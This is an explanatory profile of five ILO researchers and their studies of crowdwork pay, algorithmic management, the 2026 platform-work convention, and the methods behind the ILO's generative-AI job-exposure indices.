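# The ILO researchers behind its studies of AI and platform work: Gmyrek, Berg, Bescond, Rani and Ernst

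## Who are the five researchers, and what is their work about?

Paweł Gmyrek, Janine Berg, David Bescond, Uma Rani and Ekkehard Ernst are researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency. They wrote or co-wrote much of what the ILO has published on generative AI (AI such as ChatGPT that produces text, images, sound or code on request), on paid work found through online platforms, and on software that takes over parts of a manager's job. For instance, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Generative AI and Jobs* that one worker in four worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. The five do not form a single team. Berg has written with three of the others, while Ernst works on AI with different co-authors.

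### The ILO and its working papers

The ILO was founded in 1919 under the Treaty of Versailles and has 187 member states. It is the only UN agency that governments do not run alone. Employers' organisations and trade unions together have an equal voice with governments, as the UN platform South-South Galaxy explains in *International Labour Organization*. The three groups set labour standards and develop policies. A secretariat, the International Labour Office, does the daily work with some 2,700 staff in Geneva and about 40 countries, according to *The role of the ILO*, a guide from the global union federation IndustriALL. The abbreviation ILO can refer to either the Organization or the Office. The five researchers work for the Office, and their papers do not commit the Organization to any position.

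Most of the AI studies came out as ILO working papers. According to the notice at the front of each, these papers summarise research in progress and aim to stimulate discussion, and the opinions in them are the authors' own, not necessarily the ILO's. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler 2026), which compares the likely effects of generative AI in rich and poor countries, still carried the same wording in March 2026. A working paper needs internal approval, but it does not have the assent of the governments, employers and unions that make up the ILO. Caroline Fredrickson, the director of the ILO's Research Department, authorised both this paper and the 2025 index for publication.

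ILO staff did the research for the 2025 index under the ILO's name, but the Organization has not adopted the result as its position. The ILO's publicity blurs this distinction. Its press release *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* presents the index as a joint study by the ILO and NASK, a Polish research institute. A headline that begins "the ILO finds" is therefore only partly right.

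The first of these studies has since gone beyond working-paper status. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2023), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, made the ILO's first global estimate of how many jobs the technology could affect. A Polish economics journal received an adapted version in November 2024 and accepted it, after revision, in February 2025. That version is Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*. (The 2023 paper, the journal article and the 2025 index all have the same main title, which makes them easy to confuse.)

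### Five careers

The exposure indices, which score how far generative AI could technically do the tasks of each occupation, are mainly Gmyrek's work. He is first author of the 2023 paper, the 2025 index and the 2026 comparison of countries, and he publishes the scores for each occupation in a public chart, *Occupational exposure to Generative AI*. Infoshare's speaker profile *Pawel Gmyrek*, written for a technology conference, describes him as a social scientist who has published on multilateral funding, aid effectiveness and human rights, and who now combines traditional statistics with AI tools. He also wrote a study with Lutz and Newlands that compares GPT-4's answers with those of human respondents, listed among the ILO working papers on IDEAS, an online index of economics publications.

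Berg is an economist with a doctorate from the New School for Social Research in New York. She joined the ILO in 2002 and studied how labour laws affect an economy, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel's profile *Janine Berg*. Some of her early papers dealt with wages in Chile, and from 2008 to 2011 she was an employment specialist in the ILO's Brazil office, according to Fairwork, a research project on working conditions in the platform economy. She was then lead author of the ILO's report on non-standard employment, which includes temporary, part-time, agency and other work outside permanent full-time jobs. She also studied a related form of work called crowdwork, in which people do small tasks online for a platform. IDEAS's *Janine Marie Berg* lists two of her papers from 2016, one on why firms in developing countries hire temporary workers and one on a survey of crowdworkers'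 income security. She may have shaped the parts of the 2023 study that deal with dismissal rules and consultation between employers and workers, though she shares the authorship.

Rani first studied the informal economy, where people work largely outside the reach of labour law and social insurance. She has a doctorate in development economics from the University of Hyderabad and was an associate professor at the Gujarat Institute of Development Research before she joined the ILO in 2008, according to the iversity course page *Fair Wage Strategies in a Global Economy*. Her publications listed on the IDEAS page *Uma Rani* include work on home-based workers in India, on domestic workers, and on how many workers in developing countries minimum wages cover and whether employers comply. Since 2016 she has studied digital work. This overlaps with her earlier field, as in a 2022 paper she co-wrote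 on taxi drivers in Lebanon who compete with a ride-hailing app. She also coordinated the 2021 *World Employment and Social Outlook*, an ILO flagship report on digital labour platforms, according to the page *Uma Rani Amara* from the Society for the Advancement of Socio-Economics (SASE).

Ernst is a macroeconomist. He studied in Mannheim, Saarbrücken and Paris, and took his doctorate at the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales. He worked at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Central Bank before joining the ILO in 2008. These details come from *Ekkehard Ernst*, a profile by the American research organisation Equitable Growth, which also mentions his work on labour market reforms and on how financial markets affect jobs. Building Bridges' *Ekkehard Ernst* adds that he heads the ILO's macroeconomic policy unit and is president of the think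 tank Geneva Macro Labs.

On AI, Ernst has mainly gathered and assessed other researchers' findings. His main work here is *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a long review of theory and evidence. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) is a shorter, updated account of that review. He also speaks to the press, as in Chen's December 2025 interview, *AI's Impact on Jobs Is Overstated, ILO Chief Economist Says*. The job title in the headline is slightly wrong; he is chief macroeconomist, as the interview text correctly states.

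Bescond's part is the smallest of the five and the most technical. The 2023 paper lists Bescond as a data scientist in the ILO's Department of Statistics, while Gmyrek and Berg work in the Research Department. Bescond also wrote and maintains *Rilostat* (2025), a software package that researchers use to download the ILO's labour statistics in bulk. The 2023 study depended on such data because estimating the number of affected jobs requires combining each occupation's score with the number of people in that occupation. The ILO holds survey records detailed enough to do this for some 73 countries. Bescond most likely worked on this calculation.

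Of the five researchers, only Gmyrek and Berg co-wrote both indices. Bescond is not an author of the 2025 index. The ILO statistician among its eight authors is Balint Nafradi, who trained as a physicist and specialises in statistics on occupational safety and health, according to LSA Academy's *Meet the team*.

The posts below are the latest that documents confirm, and any of them could have changed by December 2026.

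| Researcher | Post | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gmyrek | Senior researcher, Research Department | March 2026, in the paper with Viollaz and Winkler; same title in May 2026 at Infoshare |
| Berg | Senior economist, Research Department | May 2025, in the 2025 index by Gmyrek and colleagues |
| Rani | Senior economist, Research Department | Undated profile by SASE, from 2024 or later |
| Ernst | Chief macroeconomist | December 2025, in Chen; still at the ILO in May 2026, in Merola and colleagues |
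| Bescond | Data scientist, Department of Statistics | August 2023, in the first index; maintainer of the ILO's data package in 2025, in Bescond |

### Who writes with whom

Berg connects the work on AI exposure with the work on platforms. She wrote both indices with Gmyrek. She and Rani wrote a 2019 article with Miriam Cherry on whether platforms need international regulation. Berg and Rani also wrote two book chapters published in 2021, one on working conditions in global crowdwork and one on Indian workers in outsourcing. Rani and Ernst published an article together on unemployment flows in 2011. IDEAS lists no joint paper by Berg and Ekkehard Ernst. Christoph Ernst, who wrote a 2007 article with Berg about Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, is a different person. The IDEAS lists have gaps, though, and Berg's leaves out the 2025 index.

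Most of the large studies also have partners outside the ILO. Five of the 2025 index's eight authors came from NASK, the National Research Institute under Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. This explains why the index, though global, starts from Polish job descriptions and a survey of Polish workers. Gmyrek says in an interview with the ILO, *Generative AI at work*, that the ILO and NASK also held focus groups with workers and managers in Poland and ran a national survey on the use of generative AI at work.

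Gmyrek has worked with the World Bank on developing countries. His 2026 co-authors are Mariana Viollaz, a consultant at the Bank, and Hernan Winkler, a senior economist there. Winkler also worked with him on a 2024 study of Latin America and the Caribbean. The ILO's press release *New ILO–World Bank paper highlights uneven global impact of generative AI on jobs* describes the 2026 paper as a background study for the Bank's *World Development Report*.

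Rani studies algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, reward or discipline workers, mainly with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. She wrote reports with its researchers in 2022 and 2024. She also worked with Fabian Stephany, Otto Kässi and Vili Lehdonvirta of Oxford on an index of online freelance work. Ernst wrote his review with R. Maria del Rio-Chanona of University College London, Ole Teutloff of Oxford and Copenhagen, and his ILO colleagues Rossana Merola and Daniel Samaan.

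### The basic concepts, with a teacher as the example

ISCO-08, the ILO's international classification of occupations, has ten groups at its broadest level and 436 occupations at its most detailed. Each digit in an occupation's code narrows the description. A primary school teacher's code is 2341, where 2 stands for professionals, 23 for teaching professionals, 234 for primary school and early childhood teachers, and 2341 for primary school teachers alone. Nearly all the occupations have a list of tasks, and the lists contain 3,123 tasks in total. The ten tasks for primary school teachers include preparing lesson plans, instructing children, keeping discipline, grading tests, supervising the playground and meeting parents.

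Economists who study work this way call a job a "bundle of tasks", a phrase the 2025 index takes from the labour economist David Autor. A machine that can do one of the teacher's ten tasks has not replaced the teacher, and its effect on the job depends on which task it is and how much of the job the other nine make up.

*Exposure* is the degree to which generative AI could technically do the tasks of an occupation. The 2023 study measured it by having GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, score every task from 0 (cannot be automated) to 1 (can be fully automated). For a teacher in a rich country, lesson planning scored 0.60 and instructing children 0.30. Organising sports, concerts and excursions scored 0.25, while keeping discipline and taking part in staff meetings scored 0.15 each. GPT-4 was also instructed to generate a justification for each score, and the one for discipline was that enforcing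 rules requires someone to be physically in the room.

The scores do not forecast job loss. They leave out whether a school could afford the software, whether its staff could use it, and whether the internet connection works. In the journal version, Gmyrek and colleagues complain that the public regularly misses this distinction. They point to the automation study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which has been cited more than 12,000 times, often for predictions of doom that Frey and Osborne did not make. Gmyrek also said in the ILO interview that whether an occupation disappears depends on the decision to adopt the technology and on whether workers in that occupation get the chance to learn to work with it.

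*Augmentation* means that technology takes over some of a worker's tasks and the worker keeps the rest. For example, software might draft lesson plans while the teacher corrects them and does everything else. *Automation* of the job would mean that technology takes over most or all of the ten tasks, including the playground, and the low scores give little reason to expect that from a chatbot. Augmentation may not improve the job, since a school could use the hours saved on planning to give the teacher larger classes.

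Merola and colleagues, including the ILO's Ernst, stress that the tasks of an occupation depend on one another and do not separate cleanly, which makes it difficult to treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A teacher who grades homework finds out who has fallen behind and plans the next lesson accordingly. If software does the grading, the planning may get worse, or the teacher may have to spend time reading the software's reports. The indices score tasks one at a time, so they cannot capture this dependence, and a high score on one task is weaker evidence about the whole job than it appears to be.

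The remaining terms concern how work reaches people and who supervises it. A *digital labour platform* is a company that matches workers with paid tasks through a website or app. *Crowdwork* consists of small tasks done online by workers in many countries. A school could use it to grade tests by posting them on a platform, a page at a time, for anyone with an account to mark at a few cents each, though labelling images is a more typical example. *Algorithmic management* is the use of software to organise, monitor and evaluate workers, and it doesn't require a platform. The school might keep its teacher but install a program that draws up the timetable, records how quickly the teacher returns homework, and produces a rating that decides next year's contract. Rani's 2024 report with the Joint Research Centre looked for this kind of management in ordinary workplaces in logistics and healthcare.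 The teacher would still do the same ten tasks as before, so the job's exposure score would not change.

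## What did Berg and Rani find about crowdwork and algorithmic management?

Berg and Rani found that crowdworkers earn little. In the ILO's 2017 survey, workers averaged $4.43 per paid hour, or $3.31 when unpaid time spent looking for tasks was included. Rani has since studied the software that assigns and grades work, first on platforms and then in ordinary workplaces such as hospitals. In June 2026 the ILO's member states adopted a treaty on platform work.

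### Berg's survey of 2015

In late 2015 the ILO posted a questionnaire as a paid task on two crowdwork platforms, Amazon Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower. Berg (2016) analysed 1,167 eligible responses in *Income security in the on-demand economy*. On Mechanical Turk, 686 responses came from Americans and 128 from Indians. The other 353 came from CrowdFlower workers, nearly nine in ten of whom lived in other countries. Only experienced workers could take part. Mechanical Turk workers needed 500 completed tasks and an approval rate of 95 per cent, and CrowdFlower workers needed a badge for accuracy.

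Crowdwork was the main source of income for 37 per cent of Berg's respondents, and for 49 per cent of the Indians, the highest share of any group. Berg had wanted to test the common view that crowdwork is pocket money for people with another income. Respondents worked 28.4 hours in a typical week, of which 6.6 were unpaid, or about 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour. Counting both paid and unpaid time, Americans on Mechanical Turk averaged $5.55 an hour, Indians $3.17 and CrowdFlower workers $1.77, compared with a US federal minimum wage of $7.25. In a Copenhagen talk, *An inefficient (and unfair) technological revolution*, Berg (2017) attributed the low weekly earnings, which averaged $138, to low wages rather than short hours.

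The pocket-money view is partly right, though. Six in ten of the Mechanical Turk workers had another job or business, and 40 per cent of those did crowdwork during their working hours there. One of them compared it to getting a little extra pay at the other job.

Berg also criticised a popular proposal for a safety net of individual accounts that would follow workers from one gig to the next. A group of American technology firms, academics and activists had put it forward in November 2015. Berg objected that such accounts leave working conditions as they are.

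### Five platforms in 2017

The second survey covered more platforms and countries. In *Digital labour platforms and the future of work*, Berg, Furrer and colleagues (2018) combined the 2015 answers with new ones from workers on Mechanical Turk, CrowdFlower, Clickworker, Microworkers and Prolific. Rani was one of the five authors, and another came from the German metalworkers' union IG Metall. The team again recruited workers by posting the questionnaire as a paid task at different times over several days. In 2017, 3,345 people took part, but the team dropped 995 who had left the survey unfinished, failed attention checks or answered more than once. The remaining 2,350 brought the total across both surveys to about 3,500 workers in 75 countries.

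| Platform | Year | Mean per paid hour | Mean, all hours | Median, all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, US | 2015 | $7.56 | $5.56 | $4.66 |
| Mechanical Turk, US | 2017 | $8.51 | $6.54 | $5.63 |
| Mechanical Turk, India | 2015 | $3.95 | $2.95 | $1.66 |
| Mechanical Turk, India | 2017 | $3.40 | $2.53 | $1.67 |
| CrowdFlower | 2015 | $3.04 | $1.92 | $1.00 |
| CrowdFlower | 2017 | $2.65 | $1.95 | $1.11 |
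| Clickworker | 2017 | $4.49 | $3.19 | $2.13 |
| Prolific | 2017 | $5.45 | $4.26 | $3.56 |
| Microworkers | 2017 | $3.00 | $2.15 | $1.01 |
| All platforms | 2015 | $5.92 | $4.26 | $3.33 |
| All platforms | 2017 | $4.43 | $3.31 | $2.16 |

The figures come from Berg and colleagues, who trimmed extreme values more heavily than Berg had in 2016, so their averages for 2015 differ slightly from the ones Berg published then. Most respondents in 2015 were Americans on Mechanical Turk, the best-paid group, so the drop in the overall average between the two years does not mean that pay fell.

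Unpaid time lowers a worker's hourly wage. Suppose a worker earns $4.43 for an hour of labeling images, but also spends 20 minutes, the average in 2017, searching for those tasks, checking whether clients pay reliably and taking unpaid qualification tests. The $4.43 covers 80 minutes, so the hourly wage is 4.43 × 60/80 = $3.32, which is a quarter less and almost exactly the $3.31 that the survey found. To earn $4.43 for every hour at the computer, the worker would need tasks that pay $5.91 an hour.

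For Americans on Mechanical Turk, unpaid time raised the share who earned less than the federal minimum wage from 48 to 64 per cent.

The Americans earned about 2.5 times as much per hour as the Indians on the same platform. Among workers of similar age, education and experience who did similar tasks, the ratio was 4.6. Much of this difference reflects the cost of living. The report's regression implies a gap of about 36 per cent after adjusting for what a dollar buys in each country.

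In a 2019 article, Rani and Furrer asked whether experience can give microtask workers secure work and income. The 2018 report, which they also co-wrote, has some evidence on this. In 2017, people with three or four years on Mechanical Turk earned about a third more per hour than otherwise similar people with seven to twelve months. Those with five years or more had no larger advantage. Some of the advantage may come from selection, because low earners are likely to quit. A higher hourly rate also doesn't make income secure if tasks run out. Across the five platforms, 58 per cent of workers said there were too few tasks, and 88 per cent wanted more crowdwork.

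Despite all this, only 7 per cent said they were dissatisfied with crowdwork. Many valued the flexibility and the chance to work from home, which matters most to people with an illness or small children. Berg and colleagues caution that a single question about satisfaction mostly captures how people feel about the work itself, and less about its pay or prospects.

### What surveys on platforms cannot show

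Nobody has a list of all crowdworkers, so the ILO could not draw a random sample. Its surveys therefore can't show how many crowdworkers there are, or what the average one earns. They also miss people who tried a platform and left, and those with too little experience or too low an approval rate to qualify.

The survey method probably makes pay look somewhat better than it is. A questionnaire posted as a paid task attracts people who often take surveys, and on Mechanical Turk these people earned about 29 per cent more per hour than workers who mainly did the simplest tasks. The team also excluded 48 per cent of African participants but only 18 per cent of those in Northern America, and African workers had the lowest pay of any region, at $1.33 an hour.

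Research from outside the ILO also found low pay. Hara and colleagues, whose 2018 study the report cites, used a browser plug-in to record what about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers did over two years. Their median wage was about $2 an hour with unpaid time included, and only 4 per cent earned more than $7.25, compared with 36 per cent of the Americans in the ILO's survey. The two groups are not the same, but the difference is large, and the plug-in did not rely on workers' memories of a typical week.

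The surveys are also old, since the 2017 answers predate ChatGPT by five years. A newer ILO survey covers more than a thousand web-based platform workers in 21 countries, but only in Latin America, according to Searchlight's *ILO unveils new data on web-based platform work in Latin America* (2025).

### The 2021 report and the platform business model

Rani then coordinated a much broader study, the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook 2021* (2021). It covers about 12,000 workers in 100 countries and draws on interviews with 70 businesses, 16 platform companies and 14 workers' associations. The 12,000 include the 2,350 microtask workers from 2017. The study added freelancers, competitive programmers, web-based workers in China and Ukraine, and about 5,000 app-based drivers and couriers in countries such as Ghana, India and Mexico. It also included another 2,200 workers who drove taxis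 or made deliveries without an app, as a comparison group.

App-based drivers and couriers tended to earn more per hour than their traditional counterparts, though the drivers worked 65 hours a week on average. Platform bonuses explain part of the higher pay. According to the report, investors' money subsidised both Uber's drivers and its customers while the company ran at a loss, so the pay advantage may not last.

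The report describes the platform business model in four parts:

- Platforms charge fees to workers, clients or both.
- Their software matches workers with tasks.
- Software also monitors and evaluates the work.
- The terms of service, which the platform writes alone, govern everything else, including when it may close an account.

The freelance platform PeoplePerHour had about 50 employees and mediated work for 2.4 million people. Upwork, another freelance platform, earned 62 per cent of its 2019 revenue from fees charged to workers. In *The role of digital labour platforms in transforming the world of work*, Rani argues that such fees conflict with ILO conventions on wages and private employment agencies.

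Platforms earned at least $52 billion in 2019, of which 49 per cent went to companies in the United States and 23 per cent to companies in China. These estimates are rough because Rani's team had revenue figures for only 31 per cent of the platforms they had identified, and they note that fuller data might show less concentration. The shares are based on where companies have their headquarters, not where customers pay or workers live.

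In the 2017 survey, 8 per cent of crowdworkers did tasks that train AI, though that share may well have changed since. According to the ILO report, AI start-ups rely on platform workers to label data and to complete tasks that the software cannot yet do, although customers often believe that a machine does them. Content moderation, the removal of offensive or illegal posts, is a similar case. Interviews with call-centre workers indicated that over 95 per cent of the people hired for it had degrees in engineering or computer science. Rani and Rishabh Kumar Dhir also wrote a 2024 book chapter on the subject, listed on IDEAS, with "deceptive AI" in its title.

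### How software manages platform workers

Algorithmic management on a platform starts when software assigns work using a worker's ratings, client reviews and record of refusing or cancelling jobs. Some freelance platforms also sell packages that make workers more visible to clients, which puts poorer workers at a disadvantage.

The platform or the client then monitors the work. Taxi and delivery apps track workers by GPS. According to Rani, 47 per cent of freelancers told the ILO that clients regularly monitored their hours, and 46 per cent said they regularly had to send screenshots.

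A courier can lose rating points because a restaurant was slow or traffic was heavy. On microtask platforms, a worker whose task is rejected loses the payment and may also get a lower rating. Rani writes that about 85 per cent of microtask workers considered none of their rejections justifiable. In the 2018 report, which used the same survey, 12 per cent considered all their rejections justifiable. That supports a weaker claim, since the others may have objected to only some.

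Platforms penalise workers for low ratings and for refusing jobs. About half of the drivers and couriers said they could not cancel a job without consequences, such as a fine, a lower rating or a blocked account. One Uber Eats courier in Mexico lost access for three days after cancelling an order that was far away. Platforms had deactivated the accounts of 19 per cent of the drivers and 15 per cent of the couriers, either temporarily or permanently. Most deactivations lasted a week or less, and about two-thirds of those affected thought the decision was unjustified. The survey covered only people who were still working through at least one app, so it probably undercounts permanent deactivations.

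These steps form a loop, because a low rating or a suspension also affects which jobs the software offers next. This weakens the platforms' claim that their workers are independent, since a driver has little real freedom to refuse a ride if refusing leads to fewer rides.

### Ordinary workplaces, and whether any of this is new

Rani began to look beyond platforms in the reports with the Joint Research Centre. *The Algorithmic Management of work and its implications in different contexts* (Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues, 2022) set out a conceptual framework. *Algorithmic Management practices in regular workplaces* (Rani, Pesole and Gonzalez Vazquez, 2024) followed with case studies of logistics and healthcare in France, Italy, India and South Africa. It reports that algorithmic management is widely present in these sectors, and that it simplified work processes and made them more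 efficient but brought a risk of worse jobs and intrusive surveillance. Case studies can show how a practice works at the sites studied, but they are weak evidence of how common it is.

The same four steps can occur in a warehouse. Software might assign an employee an item to fetch, time the trip with a handheld scanner and turn the times into a score for the supervisor. The last step differs most, because a platform can block an account at once, while an employer usually has to follow labour law to dismiss someone.

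In their conference paper *From Taylorism to Algorithmic Management*, Rani and Williams argue that many of these tools continue a long history of workplace surveillance. They trace it to Scientific Management, the movement around the engineer Frederick Taylor, who timed factory workers' movements about a century ago. Car plants and call centres later did similar things with computers. In their view, big data and cloud computing are new, and let firms collect far more information about each worker. They base this on earlier literature and on case studies from six sectors in seven countries.

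Rani had earlier taken a different view. The summary of the 2021 report calls algorithmic management on platforms "a fundamental departure" from traditional human resource management. The two views are easier to reconcile if monitoring is separated from automatic sanctions. Monitoring is old, and a call centre that recorded the length of every call did much the same as an app that records every delivery. Automatic sanctions are more plausibly new, since a worker can lose access to all work without a supervisor reviewing the case. Huws (2018) gives the continuity view some outside support by arguing that practices associated with crowdwork were already widespread in the rest of the labour market.

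If the tools are mostly old, existing law on privacy, dismissal and consultation may already cover much of what they do. Rani and Williams recommend checking this alongside any new rules. They also found that the effects of similar technology varied widely between workplaces, depending on managers' decisions. Data protection law and collective bargaining, both common in Europe, helped to prevent abusive uses.

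### The case for international rules

The ILO reports of 2018 and 2021 give the main reasons for international regulation, the subject of the 2019 article by Berg, Cherry and Rani. When a platform in the United States passes a German client's task to a worker in Nepal, it is unclear which country's labour law applies or who could enforce it. Workers in rich and poor countries also compete for the same tasks, which pushes prices down. A country that regulates alone may therefore achieve little. The 2021 report suggests the ILO's Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 as a model, because shipping also involves companies and workers under several jurisdictions.

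The comparison with shipping is imperfect because inspectors can board a ship in port, whereas no one inspects a file of labelled images when it crosses a border. Berg and colleagues want platforms to pay at least the minimum wage of the place where the worker lives. Clients might respond by buying fewer tasks, which could be a serious loss for someone who can only work from home. The surveys contain no evidence on how large that reduction would be. Regulation might also take away the flexibility that workers value, but this objection seems weaker because the 2018 proposals explicitly protect the freedom to decline tasks.

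The International Labour Conference, where the ILO's member states vote on new standards, decided in 2025 to develop a convention and a recommendation on platform work, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. In *The ILO Debate on Algorithmic Management Will Define Worker Rights*, Bhattacharjee and Shivakumar (2025) described one dispute over whether the law should treat platform workers as employees or as mere "users" of a commercial service.

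On 12 June 2026 the Conference adopted Convention No. 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It covers pay, safety, social security, algorithmic management and the correct classification of workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). EZA's *114th ILO Conference adopts Convention on platform work* (2026) explains that the convention applies to all digital labour platforms and to everyone who works through them, whatever their employment status. Crowdworkers should therefore benefit as well as drivers, though the convention binds only countries that ratify it.

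Several of these subjects, including classification, social security and algorithmic transparency, also appear in the recommendations that Berg and Rani helped write in 2018 and 2021. The overlap does not prove influence, because unions and courts had been raising the same issues for years.

The Convention does not cover nurses or warehouse workers whose regular employers use similar software. IndustriALL, a union federation, regards the Convention as a precedent for the wider debate on AI at work (*Workers' rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference*, 2026).

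## How do the ILO researchers measure which jobs generative AI could affect?

The researchers score every task in an occupation from 0 to 1 for how fully generative AI could do it, group occupations by the average and spread of those scores, and count the workers in each group. GPT-4 supplied all the scores for the first index, in 2023. The 2025 index, which replaced it, combines a survey of Polish workers with expert review and newer AI models. Under this index, one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure, and 3.3 per cent are in the most exposed group.

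### The 2023 method

Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond sent GPT-4 the ISCO-08 tasks one at a time, each with its occupation's code. The whole project took about 25,000 requests and roughly $600 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided.

The team scored each task twice, once for a job in a rich country and once for a job in a poor one. The results barely differed, so Gmyrek and colleagues used the rich-country scores for the whole world. They also had GPT-4 write ten tasks for each occupation. These tended to score higher than the official tasks, probably because they were vaguer, and the team kept the official lists.

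To test consistency, they had GPT-4 score five randomly chosen tasks 100 times each. Cutting and tinting hair averaged 0.06, and checking financial documents averaged 0.73. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, never exceeded 0.05. A second run would therefore have produced much the same index. But the test didn't measure accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake. For instance, GPT-4 gave a score of 0.80 to photocopying and faxing documents, and the same score to addressing envelopes by hand.

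The next step was to calculate the average (m) and standard deviation (s) of the task scores in each occupation. All tasks counted equally, because ISCO-08 has no information on how much time each one takes. Three groups mattered:

- **Automation potential:** m > 0.6 and m − s > 0.5, so most tasks score high.
- **Augmentation potential:** m < 0.4 and m + s > 0.5, so most tasks score low but a few score high.
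- **The "big unknown":** occupations between these two, which generally have a fairly high average and widely varying scores.

Estimating the number of workers in each occupation was harder, because only 59 countries had employment data for ISCO-08's most detailed occupations, and just eight of them were high-income. For a country with coarser data, the team used a ratio from countries at a similar income level. For example, if 40 per cent of the workers in a three-digit group in those countries were in occupations with automation potential, the team applied the same percentage to that group in the country with coarser data. They repeated this with broader and broader groups until the estimate covered 189 countries. The 2025 index uses the same method, and a footnote credits Bescond with calculating the employment totals.

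Clerical work was by far the most exposed broad occupational group in the 2023 index. About 24 per cent of clerical tasks scored above 0.75, which the team called high exposure, and another 58 per cent scored between 0.5 and 0.75. No other group had more than 4 per cent of its tasks highly exposed. Occupations with automation potential made up 0.4 per cent of employment in low-income countries and 5.5 per cent in high-income ones. The shares for augmentation were 10.4 and 13.4 per cent. The team used the same scores for every country, so these gaps come entirely from the mix of occupations, which includes few clerks in poor countries.

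Another index has since replaced these figures, although their journal version, listed in Polish as Gmyrek (2025), in *Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a miejsca pracy*, came out four months after that index, on 30 September 2025.

### GPT-4 compared with British respondents

Gmyrek also compared GPT-4's judgement with people's on a different question, the prestige and social value of occupations. Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands (2024), in *A Technological Construction of Society*, used 580 titles: 576 occupations and four roles such as student or retiree. In the UK, 2,429 people rated them from 0 to 100 in March 2022. Half the people rated prestige and half rated social value. GPT-4 then rated each title 50 times, instructed to answer as an average UK resident.

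The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.92 for prestige and 0.89 for social value, where 1 is a perfect correlation. GPT-4 scored jobs higher on average, at 54.1 for prestige against 45.9 from the British respondents, and 63.5 for social value against 48.9. It also misjudged many individual jobs, particularly new digital occupations and stigmatised ones. The peer-reviewed version, *A technological construction of society* (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2025), reports the same errors.

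This only weakly supports using GPT-4 to score automation. Prestige is a matter of opinion, so a good survey average is more or less correct by definition. But whether software can do a bookkeeper's work is a question of fact, and GPT-4 and the public could both be wrong about it in the same way. The match was also poorest for clerical jobs, at 0.68 for prestige. That may be because clerical jobs differ little in prestige, but these jobs matter most in the exposure index.

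The generous scores are also a concern because the index uses fixed cut-offs. If a model ranked every occupation correctly but scored them all 0.08 too high, an occupation with a true average of 0.55 would cross the 0.6 line. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond suspected that GPT-4 inflates automation scores because its training data probably included optimistic studies of automation. This is one reason they described their results as an upper limit. The British study doesn't show that GPT-4 inflates scores in this way.

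### How the 2025 index works

Gmyrek and colleagues began the 2025 index with a much longer list, the 29,753 tasks in Poland's national classification of occupations. They had three AI models score every task, but the results differed. Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 scored most tasks below 0.25 or above 0.6, while the scores from GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o were spread over more of the scale. The team could not tell which model's scores to trust, so they sought human judgments.

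They sampled 2,861 tasks and surveyed 1,640 people employed in Poland. Each person rated 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group, such as managers or clerks. The team dropped 105 people who had answered "don't know" to most questions, along with the remaining "don't know" answers. That left 1,535 people and 52,558 scores.

Experts from the ILO, NASK and the Polish labour ministry then reviewed 608 of the tasks. They saw the average survey score for each and could keep it or enter their own. They consistently lowered the scores for manual work. Workers had given welding 0.43, perhaps with welding robots in mind, and the experts cut it to 0.05. They raised the scores for some office and household tasks, such as estimating a household budget, which rose from 0.37 to 0.64.

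For each task, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 received the scores from both groups and proposed a final one, with reasons. The instructions described the workers as having practical knowledge and the experts as having more theoretical knowledge, so that the models would not automatically favour the experts. The models still favoured the experts in both examples, with final scores of 0.05 for welding and 0.64 for the household budget. For keeping records of children's classes, they proposed 0.30, between the workers' 0.16 and the experts' 0.43.

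The two models' proposals correlated at 0.96, which Gmyrek and colleagues present as a strength. But some of that agreement comes from both models starting with the same two numbers.

The models then adjusted the scores of the other 2,253 survey tasks, guided by similar tasks that the experts had reviewed. The 2,861 scores became a reference library. To score a new task, the system gave GPT-4o the 30 most similar tasks in the library, along with the 50 highest-scoring and the 50 lowest-scoring ones. It scored the ISCO-08 tasks this way and later the whole Polish list. The researchers checked by hand the 364 ISCO-08 tasks whose scores had moved by more than a quarter since 2023.

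In a test on tasks held back from the library, the predictions differed from the arbiters' scores by 0.05 to 0.07 on average. That error is small, but as in 2023, the test is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy, because the arbiters' own scores were the benchmark. Human judgement also covers less of the index than the survey's size suggests, since the experts reviewed only about 2 per cent of the Polish tasks.

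### From scores to exposure gradients

The 2025 index sorts occupations into four exposure gradients and two lower categories, again using the average (m) and the standard deviation (s).

| Category | Rule | Example (m, s) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | m ≥ 0.6 and m − s ≥ 0.5 | Data entry clerks (0.70, 0.03) |
| Gradient 3 | 0.5 ≤ m < 0.6 and m + s ≥ 0.5 | Translators (0.59, 0.11) |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 ≤ m < 0.5 and m + s ≥ 0.5 | Graphic designers (0.49, 0.09) |
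| Gradient 1 | m < 0.4 and m + s ≥ 0.5 | Shop sales assistants (0.38, 0.16) |
| Minimal exposure | m < 0.5 and m + s > 0.4, but in no gradient | Lawyers (0.36, 0.09) |
| Not exposed | All others | Primary school teachers (0.26, 0.09) |

Primary school teachers, for example, have an average of 0.26, which is too low for gradients 2 to 4. Adding the standard deviation of 0.09 gives 0.35, below the 0.5 needed for gradient 1 and the 0.4 needed for minimal exposure. Teachers are therefore "not exposed", even though a chatbot can help to plan lessons.

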